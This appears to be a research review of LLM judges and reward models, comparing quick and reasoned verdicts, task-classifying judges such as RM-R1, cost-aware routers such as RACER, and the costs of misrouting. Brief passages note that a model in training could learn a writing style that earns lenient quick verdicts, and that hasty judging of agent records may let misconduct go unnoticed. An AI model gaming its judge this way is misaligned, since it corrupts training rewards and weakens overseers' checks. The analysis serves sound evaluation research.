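A judge's accuracy can rise without its judgment improving if most answers are correct and it accepts nearly all of them. On easy school mathematics, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, but 94% of the answers were correct and the judge accepted 99% of them. On the balanced mathematics set in the table, which avoids this problem, the same judge did ten points worse when it saw the reasoning.

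Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answers unchanged. The share of answers GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. The judges were evidently responding to how smoothly the reasoning read, and especially to how it began.

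These results concern what a judge reads rather than how it judges. A judge that did its own reasoning might check the answerer's steps one by one and find the false premise, or it might just restate the argument. Whether reading the reasoning helps also depends on the purpose of the check. Reading an agent's reasoning can help OpenAI's monitors catch misbehaviour, but when a judge has to decide whether a claim is true, reasoning from a system that doesn't know may make an answer more persuasive without adding evidence.

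### Whether the labels favour analysis

People who build a benchmark have to decide which answer in each pair is right, and they have good reason to keep the pairs whose labels they can defend. This could make reasoning judges look better than they are. The risk is small in mathematics, where a wrong sum is wrong however anyone judges it. On open-ended tasks, the labels come from people, and how those people formed their opinions may determine whether AI judges score better with or without written reasoning.

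The annotators of WritingPreferenceBench worked analytically. To qualify, they had to critique sample texts and justify their views in detail, following the scoring guide. They then trained for eight hours, partly by discussing their disagreements over practice examples. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text by at least one point on a four-point scale. This makes the labels more reliable, but it may filter out preferences that readers hold strongly but cannot explain. If Sieck and colleagues are right about features that are hard to put into words, impressions should do best on the pairs that were filtered out for this reason.

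LitBench's readers, by contrast, simply clicked on stories they liked, and the judge that gave a single letter did better than the one that reasoned. So each mode may do best against labels that people produced in a similar way. The evidence is thin because the benchmarks differ in many other ways too. LitBench uses stories by people, WritingPreferenceBench uses texts by AI models, and the judges had different training. The 80.7% in *UniCreative* would also count against the idea if it comes from LitBench's stories.

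Labels from quick impressions also have faults. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and noticed that the winners often had a twist or a surprising joke. They also used one of their trained direct judges to pick the best and worst of many new AI-written stories for each prompt. People recruited online preferred the story it picked as best 57% of the time and the one it picked as worst 41% of the time. This is much weaker than the 78% agreement with upvotes, so the judge had probably learned, in part, the tastes of one Reddit forum's users.

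Researchers could separate the effect of the task from the effect of the labels by having one group label a set of stories at a glance and another label the same stories with a scoring guide. They could then run one model in both modes against each set of labels. If the better mode changed with the labels, the apparent crossover would come from the labels rather than the task. For research proposals, they could carry out both proposals in a pair and compare the results instead of relying on opinion, but this would be slow and expensive, and somebody would still have to judge which results were more useful.

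## Judges that classify the task first

Long reasoning helps AI judges greatly on some items and hardly at all on others, so several research groups have built judges that select a method for each item before judging it. Some classify the task by type and then follow a procedure written for that type. Others use a router that predicts which mode will give the right verdict, without classifying the task.

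### Naming a type, then following its procedure

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, describe a family of judges that name the type. One member of this family had the highest score on WritingPreferenceBench. The judge receives a question and two answers, and its instructions tell it to give the question one of two labels before doing anything else:

- **Reasoning** covers mathematics, coding and anything that needs domain knowledge, deduction in several steps or combining information to reach a conclusion.
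- **Chat** covers open-ended or factual conversation, changes of style, safety questions and general requests for help that need no deep reasoning.

If the label is Reasoning, the judge writes its own solution to the problem and checks both answers against it. If the label is Chat, the judge writes a rubric for that question, weights each criterion, explains its choices, and then grades both answers by the rubric. For example, it would work out a sum before checking two answers to it, but before grading two letters of condolence it would decide how much warmth should count.

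RM-R1 writes out its reasoning in both branches, so both are analytic. The task label changes only the kind of analysis. Because RM-R1 never judges by intuition, its results cannot show that intuition suits some tasks better.

The two categories also overlap. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The question could count as Reasoning because it needs domain knowledge, or as Chat because it is factual conversation. The judge chose Chat, gave accuracy 40% of the marks in its rubric, and picked the right answer. A version with less training also chose Chat, but picked the wrong answer because its rubric left out accuracy.

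### What the labels add

Chen and colleagues first trained general-purpose Qwen models to imitate written judgments of about 8,700 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the judgments, and OpenAI's o3 corrected the roughly one quarter that had the wrong verdict. They then trained the models on about 64,000 pairs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The reward didn't depend on the task label, so a judge that called a mathematics problem Chat still earned 1 if it picked the better answer.

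The largest version of this judge, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.2% on three benchmarks. The best earlier judge in the comparison averaged 78.8% with 70 billion parameters. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Chen and colleagues added them one at a time and tested each version on RewardBench:

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
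| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| With a rubric for every question | 93.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| With labels and two procedures | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| With imitation first (full RM-R1) | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

Adding the labels raised the average by 0.7 points. Most of the gain came from mathematics and coding, where the judge got about 30 more of the 1,431 pairs right. The choice of test pairs would not explain a gain that large, but variation between training runs might, since there is only one result for each version.

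The judge with labels also solved mathematics problems first, while the judge without labels wrote a rubric even for these. The gain may therefore come from solving the problem rather than from the label, and a judge that solved problems whenever it could might not need labels. Chen and colleagues also trained judges from DeepSeek reasoning models, using a prompt that has no classification step in the abridged form they print. The largest averaged 81.5%, slightly more than the judge with labels. This comparison is loose because the two judges started from different models, but it does not suggest that a good judge needs labels.

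Another of their experiments bears on whether RM-R1 should have an intuitive branch. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter model to give only a verdict. It scored 0.5 points lower than RM-R1 on RewardBench, 3.7 lower on RM-Bench and 7.1 lower on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in everyday situations. The gap was widest on RMB, which includes a lot of ordinary conversation, where an intuitive verdict might have seemed good enough. The two judges also differed in training method, so it is uncertain how much of the gap is due to mode. Still, the result gives no reason to send Chat questions to a judge that gives only a verdict.

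### Choosing what to check

Some newer judges choose their criteria based on the type of task. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built one that uses screenshots to decide whether an agent operating a computer did what the user asked. In one case, the user wanted a particular line length in a code editor, but the agent entered the right number for a related option instead. A judge that checks only for the number will accept this.

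Xiong and colleagues' system, AdaptRubric, sorts the user's instruction into one of eight categories, such as deleting things or sending messages. One of the eight is for instructions that fit nowhere else. The system then fetches a ready-made rubric for the category and adds up to two checks for details of the instruction. Averaged over eight underlying models, it was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 85.0% and 82.7% for the two main competing methods. Xiong and colleagues emphasise a gain of 3.6 points on a related measure called F1, but this is over the average of the two competing methods. The gain over the better one is 1.7 points.

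*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Sanders, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that tags a model's reasoning with keywords for the mistakes it might contain, then checks the reasoning against only the descriptions filed under those keywords. The keywords are deliberately broad and a text can have several, so one wrong tag doesn't necessarily make the judgment wrong. An RM-R1 judge, by contrast, relies on a single label. Like RM-R1, both of these systems use analysis whatever type they choose.

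### Predicting which mode will be right

RACER, the router in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, does choose between modes, although its cheaper mode still writes a short explanation before the verdict. Its aim is to

maximise E[r(z, a)] subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

Here z is an item (a question and two answers), and a is the mode the router picks. The reward r is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The cost c is token use as a multiple of the short mode's, and E is the average over items. With a budget C of 4, the judge may use on average up to four times as many tokens as it would using only the short mode.

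To stay within the budget, RACER puts a price, λ, on tokens. Apart from some refinements, it should choose long reasoning when

p(long) − p(short) > λ × (c(long) − c(short))

where p is the chance of a right verdict in each mode. Suppose long reasoning costs 6, the short mode costs 1 and λ is 0.02. Long reasoning is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right verdict by more than 10 points. If the budget is generous, λ falls to zero and the router simply picks the mode more likely to be right.

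### Preparing for different data

A router that learned from one mix of tasks may later face another. RACER prepares for this by training on the worst mix within a certain distance of its training data. It measures the distance by KL divergence:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of item i in the training data and qᵢ is its share in the changed mix. The divergence is zero if the mixes are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose the training data are half conversation and half mathematics. A 60% to 40% mix has a divergence of 0.02, and an 80% to 20% mix has a divergence of 0.19. With a limit of 0.05, the router's training would account for the first mix but not the second. The full aim is to maximize accuracy on the permitted mix where accuracy is lowest, while keeping the cost within budget on the permitted mix where cost is highest.

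RACER does not need to search through all these mixes, because the worst one gives more weight to items the judge gets wrong:

weight of item i ∝ e^((average reward − rᵢ) / τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights change. At τ = 1, the value in the main tests, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one. If the judge is wrong on 20% of items, those items get 40% of the weight. RACER can treat costs the same way, giving extra weight to expensive items.

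Reweighting the training data cannot protect against kinds of task that are missing from it. Developers also have to decide whether to protect accuracy, cost or both. In a smaller experiment, protecting accuracy worked best when the new items were cheaper to judge than the training items. When they were more expensive, protecting cost kept the router within budget but lowered its accuracy. *Reasoning Is Not Free* advises developers to choose according to the change they expect, but they may not know what to expect. The main benchmark tests protected only accuracy.

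### Training the router

The training works as follows:

1. The judge assesses 40,000 labelled pairs in both modes. For each mode, the researchers record whether the verdict was right and how many tokens it took.
2. Another model turns the text of the question and both answers into a list of numbers. A small neural network turns these numbers into a probability of choosing long reasoning.
3. The router draws a mode for each item and looks up the recorded result and cost.
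4. It reweights the items to imitate the worst mix.
5. It adjusts the network towards choices that gave right verdicts at an acceptable price. If spending is over budget it raises λ, and if spending is under budget it lowers λ.
6. After 60 passes through the data, the researchers keep the most accurate version that stayed within budget on a separate set of items.

With a budget of 4, RACER's average score across three benchmarks was 72.2% for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 85.8% for the 4-billion model and 90.0% for the 8-billion model. These scores are between 0.6 and 1.1 points above the best of three rival routers. Part of this lead may come from using more of the budget. For the largest model, RACER used 3.9, while the best rival used 3.4 and scored 88.9%.

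A simpler method is to ask the judge whether it needs to reason about an item. When the researchers tried this, all three models answered yes more than 99% of the time, so the method saved almost no reasoning. A small network trained on the judge's record was much better than the judge itself at predicting when reasoning was needed.

### Reasoning only when unsure

A judge's confidence in a quick verdict can be more useful than its answer to a direct question. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to begin with a single letter, A or B, naming the better answer. The system then checks how far apart the probabilities of the two letters are and how much probability went to other words. If both measures indicate doubt, it adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which triggers written reasoning by the same model. The 8-billion-parameter model takes about a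 tenth of a second for a quick verdict and 27 seconds for a reasoned one. Wu and colleagues mention CAMEL as another judge from 2026 that adapts its reasoning.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies the idea using two models. A reward model that takes less compute scores every answer, and DeepSeek-R1 judges the cases where the reward model's scores are uncertain. This works better than sending DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen cases. However, DeepSeek-R1 also has more knowledge than the reward model, so its success does not show that reasoning made the difference.

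If a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, reasoning for longer may not help. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that searches the web in such cases and judges again, which gives it new evidence without changing its mode of judgment. If it is still unsure, it can decline to give a verdict. Badshah and colleagues use labelled examples to set the confidence levels the system needs, which lets them guarantee, with high probability, that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

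### Saving cost or gaining accuracy

A developer might switch modes to save computing power or to get more verdicts right. The table compares switching with always using one mode. "Fast-Slow" is Wu and colleagues' system, and the other rows are for RACER. The last column gives the token savings over always using long reasoning.

| Judge | Always short | Always long | Switching | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
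| Fast-Slow, 4 billion parameters | 76.9% | 81.5% | 81.4% | 19% |
| Fast-Slow, 8 billion | 77.6% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 23% |
| RACER, Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 70.0% | 78.4% | 72.2% | 81% |
| RACER, Qwen3, 4 billion | 82.0% | 86.5% | 85.8% | 46% |
| RACER, Qwen3, 8 billion | 82.2% | 87.9% | 90.0% | 39% |
| RACER, Llama pair | 67.3% | 79.9% | 80.9% | 30% |

There is good evidence that these judges save compute. Fast-Slow was almost exactly as accurate as constant reasoning while using about a fifth fewer tokens, so with the larger model the same budget could cover nearly 30% more items. Choosing the right items for reasoning also matters. With a budget of 2, RACER scored 79.4% on the Llama pair, while a router that picked items at random scored 73.0% and used more compute. Too tight a budget can lower scores. The smallest Qwen3 model lost six points with a budget of 4, which covers long reasoning on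 only about one item in six because long reasoning uses 19 times as much compute as the model's short mode.

The evidence for gaining accuracy is much weaker. RACER appears to gain two points with the largest Qwen3 model, but the scores for switching and for constant reasoning come from separate tables that may average the benchmarks differently. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the paper reports RACER's score as 85.8% in one place and 86.7% in another at the same budget. The one-point gain for the Llama pair comes from two different models, since the long mode uses a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason, and the two may differ in knowledge as well as in mode. Fast-Slow avoids both problems by comparing single-letter answers with written reasoning in one model, and switching changed that model's accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

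Wu and colleagues are more hopeful because the quick verdict was often right when the reasoned one was wrong. This happened in 18% of JudgeBench cases, so a router that always picked the better verdict would score 90%, compared with 72% for reasoning every time. But a coin toss would also be right on half of the reasoning judge's mistakes, so a router that always picked the better of the reasoned verdict and the coin toss would score 86%.

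A better test is whether quick verdicts do especially well on items that reasoning gets wrong. On JudgeBench, quick verdicts were right on 65% of those items, the same as their overall accuracy. On RewardBench they were right on 86% of those items, compared with 88% overall, and on RM-Bench on 35%, compared with 80% overall. Quick verdicts had no special strength where reasoning failed. The two modes often made unrelated mistakes, but a router can benefit from this only if some feature of the item or verdict indicates which mode to trust.

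### What the systems look at

None of these judges directly measures the task properties on Hammond's list, such as the number of cues or whether a known rule combines them. RM-R1's Reasoning label comes closest because it covers mathematics and coding problems, which usually have rules for reaching the right answer. But the label also covers anything that needs domain knowledge, where an expert may recognise the answer without following a rule.

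RACER's router could in principle detect some of Hammond's properties, because its input includes the full text of the question and both answers. It could also learn that certain subjects or phrases went with long reasoning in its training data. It would then be sorting by surface, in Hammond's terms, and might fail on an item whose wording suggests one subject but whose solution needs another. The list of numbers that represents the text does not show which of these the router has learned.

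A system can also sort tasks by how well a model does on them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adaptive Deep Reasoning* for a model that solves mathematics problems. They count a problem as easy if the model usually gets it right with short reasoning, whatever the problem's topic or school grade. Correct short answers earn a higher reward than correct long ones on easy problems, and a lower reward on hard ones. Difficulty defined this way depends on the model as well as the problem, so the sorting has to be redone when the model changes. Sorting separately for each model is reasonable, given that reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on artificial grammars but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

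Routers that rely on confidence come closest to contradicting Hammond. His theory favours intuition when the cues leave the right answer uncertain, whereas Fast-Slow starts to reason when the judge's confidence is low. But Hammond meant uncertainty that remains however well anyone uses the cues, and a judge can have low confidence for other reasons. It may have low confidence in the answer to a long calculation because it has not yet done the work, which reasoning can fix. It may also have low confidence about which of two stories readers will prefer because readers are almost evenly split. Fast-Slow will reason in both cases, although reasoning may not help with the stories.

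## What goes wrong when a task is misclassified

Classifying tasks before judging them adds a new source of error, because the system can choose the wrong mode for an item it would otherwise have judged correctly. Classification is worthwhile only if the improvement in other judgments outweighs these errors.

### How accurate the classifier has to be

Suppose reasoning is better by L points on a share p of tasks, and direct judging is better by G points on the rest. A developer can have the judge reason about everything, or add a classifier that gets a share e of each kind of task wrong. Compared with constant reasoning, the classifier gains G points on every task it correctly sends to direct judging and loses L points on every task it sends there by mistake. It comes out ahead only if

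(1 − p) × G × (1 − e) > p × L × e

so the break-even error rate is

e = (1 − p)G / ((1 − p)G + pL)

In an invented example, 70% of tasks need reasoning. Judging one of these intuitively loses 15 points (L), and reasoning through one of the other tasks loses 3 (G). Always reasoning therefore scores 0.9 points below perfect classification (0.3 × 3). Misclassifying every task would lose 11.4 points (0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 3), so the break-even error rate is 0.9 / 11.4, or about 8%. Compared with always reasoning, a classifier with 5% errors gains 0.33 points, and one with 10% errors loses 0.24.

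The break-even rate would rise to about 15% if G were 6, which is roughly how far the direct judges led the reasoning judges on LitBench's stories. Confirming a small G takes many labelled items. If the two modes disagree on 10% of items, a developer needs about 450 labelled items for a 3-point gap to be two standard errors from zero.

Reasoning about a task that suits direct judging loses 3 points (G), while judging a calculation by impression loses 15 (L). Direct judging is the better choice only when the chance that an item needs reasoning is below G / (G + L), which is one in six here. The classifier should therefore lean towards reasoning. One that sends only 1% of the reasoning tasks to direct judging, but sends half of the tasks that suit direct judging to reasoning, gains 0.35 points, slightly more than a classifier with 5% errors in both directions.

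The formula assumes that the misclassified tasks are typical of their kind. Losses on them may be larger than average, since both the classifier and the direct judge will tend to get a task wrong if it looks simple but isn't. Suppose the 15-point average comes from a 60-point loss on a quarter of the reasoning tasks and no loss on the others. If all the classifier's errors fall on that quarter, using a classifier with a 5% error rate loses 2.1 points and gains less than 0.9.

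Average accuracy also counts every wrong verdict equally. Over 10,000 items, the classifier with 5% errors gets about 86 more verdicts right than constant reasoning on the tasks that suit direct judging, and about 53 fewer on the others. Constant reasoning is the better policy if each lost verdict does more than 1.6 times as much harm as each gained one does good. For example, the gains might be better choices between two drafts of a letter, while the losses might include approvals of code that deletes customers' data. Developers should give rare errors more weight than average accuracy when nobody will check the item again or when the damage cannot be undone.

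### Checking by impression

If a system uses direct judging for a task that needs checking, it can accept a fluent wrong answer. For example, a judge with its reasoning switched off preferred a detailed but wrong count of the 7s in a product.

GPT-4o had a similar problem grading legal work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the written exam for members of the Polish National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o, given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, then graded their work. It gave higher marks than the examining committee throughout, and barely distinguished the best work from much worse work. Its marks for style and language were close to the committee's. The gap was largest for the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic, where GPT-4o gave very high marks and overlooked many weaknesses that the examiners had listed.

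This case shows what the result of misclassifying a task would look like, although nothing was misclassified because no classifier was involved. It also shows that a judge can be given the right criteria and still not check the work against them.

### Scoring by criteria where no rule exists

The opposite error is to judge by explicit criteria when nobody can state what makes one answer better. The judgment may then depend mostly on points that are easy to state. A rubric for wedding speeches might give marks for thanking both families, including an anecdote and finishing within five minutes. A dull speech that does all of this would score higher than a funny and moving one that thanks only one family.

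This is mostly inferred from the studies of people who had to give reasons and of LitBench's reasoning judges, none of which involved a classifier. The damage is probably smaller on average than when a judge fails to check, because measured values of G are small.

### One label for a mixed task

Many requests combine a part that needs checking with a part that does not. For example, a user might ask a model to enliven a press release sentence saying that a drug eased symptoms in some patients, and the model might write that the drug eases patients' symptoms. A system that labels the request as style may reward the new sentence even though it drops "some". RM-R1 should label this request Chat, but its judge can still add accuracy to the rubric. A wrong or incomplete label does less harm when the procedure that follows allows other checks.

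A single score can hide the same problem within one answer. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup. The sample answer states that Qatar was the host and that its capital is Dubai, and so concludes Dubai. The conclusion follows from the steps, but the second step is false. A judge that gives one mark for quality may score this answer highly, and the mark will not distinguish the sound logic from the factual error.

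These are illustrations, and there seem to be no measurements of how often a single label causes such errors.

### Several defensible answers

Some questions have more than one right answer, and a system can misclassify them by treating them as if they had only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this error affects the choice of an LLM judge. Rating indeterminacy means that a single rater can find several ratings correct, because the item lacks context or the instructions are vague. For example, a comment may be toxic if it is sincere but harmless if it is a joke between friends.

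Developers usually make raters pick one answer, then choose the AI judge that agrees with them most. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen this way performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen when raters could mark every answer they found reasonable.

Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information. Suppose half the raters call a comment toxic and half do not. Each rater may see only one reasonable answer, or they may all think both answers are reasonable and pick one at random. The forced ratings are the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a moderator who wants to remove everything that could reasonably count as toxic. Half the raters accept the toxic reading in the first case, and all of them do in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, nobody can recover the full set of reasonable answers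 from forced ratings unless the options cover every combination of reasonable answers. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable.

People and models also settle doubtful cases differently. If people tend to label doubtful cases "toxic" and a judge model tends to label them "not toxic", they will seem to disagree even if the same cases are ambiguous to both. In the toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best judge when raters could give several answers but came second to last when they had to choose one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first under forced choice, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

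The study concerns how developers validate judges, not how a classifier sorts tasks, but it still affects the break-even calculation. L and G are differences in accuracy. If the labels allow only one answer to questions that have several, a gap between the modes may reflect only how each mode settles doubtful cases.

### Choosing a mode by how the task looks

Research on people suggests that errors in choosing a mode follow a pattern rather than being spread randomly over all kinds of task. Inbar, Cone and Gilovich (2010), in *People's Intuitions About Intuitive Insight and Intuitive Choice*, proposed that people follow reason when a task resembles reasoning, in that it looks precise or comes in steps, and follow intuition when it looks vague or calls for a single overall response.

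Twenty-two students rated 25 decisions by how far each should rest on intuition or reason. They rated choosing a dessert as one of the decisions best suited to intuition, and choosing a city for a toxic waste dump as the one best suited to reason. Other people rated how objectively one could tell whether each decision had worked out, and these ratings correlated .89 with the preference for reason. In the next study, ratings of how far each decision proceeds step by step correlated .82 with the preference for reason. Another group ranked the decisions by importance. Objectivity and step-by-step structure each still predicted the preference for reason when the analysis included importance, which had no significant effect of its own.

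In the fourth study, 31 students gave similar ratings for 40 consumer products. They preferred reason more for complex products such as computers than for simple ones such as toothpaste (a correlation of .41, or .34 after allowing for price). This is the opposite of Dijksterhuis's advice to leave complex choices to unconscious thought. Inbar and colleagues point out that it also differs from what Hammond's theory predicts. Choosing a car or apartment involves many overlapping cues, which should induce intuition, yet people say they would rather reason about it.

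The last two studies involved real choices with better and worse options. Forty-one students could win a cookie if the experimenter drew a blue piece from a jar. One jar held 1 blue piece out of 10, and the other held 9 out of 100. The second jar has worse odds but tempts people because it has more winning pieces. Thirty-eight percent chose the jar with the better odds when the draw alone decided the prize, compared with 70% when the draw was the first of three tasks, laid out in a flow chart.

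In the final study, participants chose between a bowl with equal numbers of winning and losing marbles and a covered bowl whose contents were unknown but slightly favourable on average. Half chose the covered bowl when the experimenter described the contents in exact numbers, compared with 22% when the description used words such as "about" and "a few".

The evidence from the two experiments is modest. Both differences were only just significant (p about .04), and the marble study excluded 13 of its 62 participants for misunderstanding the bowls. In the cookie study, the experimenter came close to guessing the hypothesis, so she may have influenced the students. But the results are consistent with the strong correlations in the opinion studies, and with the finding that the display affected the highway engineers' mode at least as much as the underlying task did.

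The flow chart changed the students' choices but not the odds in either jar, so the right choice stayed the same. Choosing by appearance is often sensible, because decisions with objective outcomes can usually be checked. Errors will be concentrated in tasks whose appearance and structure don't match, such as a false claim written in friendly prose or a matter of taste presented in a table of numbers.

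### Whether AI routers do the same

Routers that choose between models, rather than between modes of judging, show a similar pattern. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested a router that sends each query to either GPT-4o or a much weaker model. The router sent all the simple test queries, including easy arithmetic, code and translation, to GPT-4o, although the weaker model answered them just as well. The researchers conclude that the router responded to a query's category rather than its complexity. These errors wasted money but did not lower accuracy.

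In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, on 800 queries from eight categories. None of the routers beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and the worst was more than 10 points below it. No router scored above .20 on a measure of whether harder queries went to stronger models, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Most sent nearly all the queries from a given benchmark to the same model, regardless of difficulty.

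This happens partly because developers design routers to get the most accuracy for a given budget. A strong model helps most on questions of medium difficulty. In the standard model of test performance that Wang and colleagues use, the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). Suppose a strong model has ability 1 and a weak one has ability −1. At difficulty 0, the strong model is right 73% of the time and the weak one 27%, so switching to the strong model gains 46 percentage points. At difficulty 4, they are right about 5% and 1% of the time, so switching gains only 4 points. A router designed this way will therefore leave the hardest questions with the weak model.

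Answer length has a similar effect. Every question counts equally towards accuracy, but long answers cost more to produce, so it is cheaper to use the strong model on questions with short answers. In five of the 14 settings, questions with longer answers tended to go to cheaper models, although harder questions usually had longer answers.

A router that chooses between modes of judging under a token budget could learn the same habits. It might give quick verdicts to long records of an agent's work, which take many tokens to reason about and have more places where misconduct could go unnoticed. If neither mode can judge an item, a quick verdict saves tokens but is still worthless. Such items should go to a person or a better-equipped judge, and a router with only two modes cannot send them there.

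Wang and colleagues built a router that sent harder queries to the stronger model, but it was no more accurate than choosing between the models at random. They conclude that a router can add little when both models are good.

### When the data change

A router that sorts tasks by appearance relies on how appearance and structure are linked in its training data. If the mathematics questions in that data are hard, the router may learn to send all mathematics to analytic judgment, including trivial sums. If they are easy, it may learn to use intuitive judgment for all of it.

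A change in the mix of tasks can also make a classifier harmful, even if its error rate stays the same. In the invented case, a classifier with a 5% error rate gained 0.33 points when 70% of the tasks needed reasoning, but it loses 0.39 points if that share rises to 90%.

A change of data can also push a router over its token budget. In one of the experiments in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as the short mode on the training data and 4.7 times as many on the new data. A router with an average budget of twice the short mode's tokens can use reasoning on about 42% of the training items. If it uses reasoning on the same share of the new items, its average token use rises to about 2.5 times that of the short mode, a quarter over budget. RACER still beat a random choice of items on benchmarks it had not seen, so a router can remain useful when the data changes.

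### Errors that become training rewards

A misclassification does more harm when the verdict serves as a training reward. Suppose the classifier treats summarization as a matter of style, so a direct judge scores the summaries. A model that writes smooth summaries with invented details will earn high rewards, even if the judge checks facts carefully on other tasks.

The model in training may also influence the classification. RM-R1 classifies tasks by the question alone, which the model cannot change. RACER's router also takes the answers as input, so a model could learn to write in a style that gets a quick and lenient verdict. The error rate in the break-even formula would then rise during training, and a test run beforehand would underestimate it.

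This is an inference, because the experiment that trained models against direct and reasoning judges had no classifier. A fair test would train one model against a judge that always reasons and another against a judge that a classifier switches between direct and reasoning modes, then have people rate both models.

### The fault in GPT-5's switching

A failure outside judging shows that a router can make a system perform badly even when all its models work. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a group of models, some built for speed and others for reasoning, with a router to choose between them. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the router as a fix for a confusing menu of models.

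Users soon complained. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which Altman said that the automatic switch had broken for part of the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Altman added that OpenAI was changing the decision boundary so that users would get the right model more often. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports the same explanation.

This was an outage, and OpenAI didn't say how many queries went to the wrong model, either during it or in normal operation. The change to the decision boundary suggests that ordinary misrouting was also a concern. Users saw only that the answers had got worse and blamed the model. Misrouting could be just as hard to notice in a routed judge, because a hasty verdict has the same format as a careful one. Developers could catch it by tracking the share of items sent to each mode and triggering an alert when that share jumps.

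About four months later, OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest plan, who then got a fast model unless they chose reasoning themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* lists several reasons. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. A source told WIRED that slow reasoning had reduced the number of daily users. Reasoning also cost more, and the router had raised its use among free users from under 1% to 7%. OpenAI evidently considered more than accuracy, and people who run AI judges also face pressure to save time and money.

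### Reasoning by default

The simplest remedy is to reason about every task unless there is good evidence against doing so for a particular kind. In the invented case, this policy loses at most 0.9 points, and no classifier can send a calculation to the wrong mode. Its main drawback is that it uses more computing power. It also doesn't help with mixed tasks or questions with several answers, because a judge can reason at length about the wrong criterion.

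### Running both modes

A developer could also run both modes on every item and send disagreements to a person or a stronger judge. Adding a direct verdict to a reasoned one takes little extra compute, but this check misses errors that both modes make. In the comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning judges on RewardBench, the 4-billion-parameter judge's two modes disagreed on 26.5% of the Chat Hard pairs. The reasoning mode was wrong on 21.2% of the pairs, and both modes were wrong on about 17%. Escalating every disagreement would therefore have caught less than a fifth of the reasoning mode's errors while requiring review of about a quarter of the pairs.

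Using disagreement between the two modes to flag errors would have worked better on ordinary chat, where the modes disagreed on only 4.5% of pairs and those pairs included nearly half of the reasoning mode's errors. But ordinary chat had few errors to catch. *Reasoning Is Not Free* also found that the possible gain from picking the better of the two verdicts shrinks as models get larger.

### Splitting mixed tasks

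For the press release, one judge could check whether the edit kept the facts and another could judge the style. An edit that changes the facts should fail however well it reads, so the developer shouldn't average the two verdicts. With averaging, a lively style can make up for a false claim, which is the error that splitting the task was supposed to prevent.

Zhang and colleagues ran into a related problem. They scored each step of a model's reasoning on seven aspects, including whether it followed from earlier steps and whether documents supported it, and combined the scores into a training reward. A low score for logic or factual support capped the reward for that step. Models trained with this reward did no better than models trained without it, and removing any one aspect changed the result by at most one question in a hundred. Zhang and colleagues blame combining the scores into a single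 number, but the training runs were short and noisy enough to hide a small benefit.

### Limiting what a verdict can decide

They had more success with restricting the judge's power. Small models produced several answers to each question, and the system had to choose one to return. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with its hidden reasoning switched off, so it was close to a direct judge. For questions that needed facts from several documents, the system followed these rules:

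- It returns the most common answer by default.
- It returns the judge's choice only if that answer appears word for word in the retrieved documents and the most common answer does not.
- It returns a newly written answer only if that answer appears in the documents and neither of the others does.

For arithmetic, the system worked out its own answer with a consistency check and returned it. If it got no usable result, it returned the most common answer.

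The table shows the percentage of correct answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers draw on several documents. Zhang and colleagues finalized the rules before running the last test.

| How the system chose | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, final 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
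| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge decides | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Judge with limits | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

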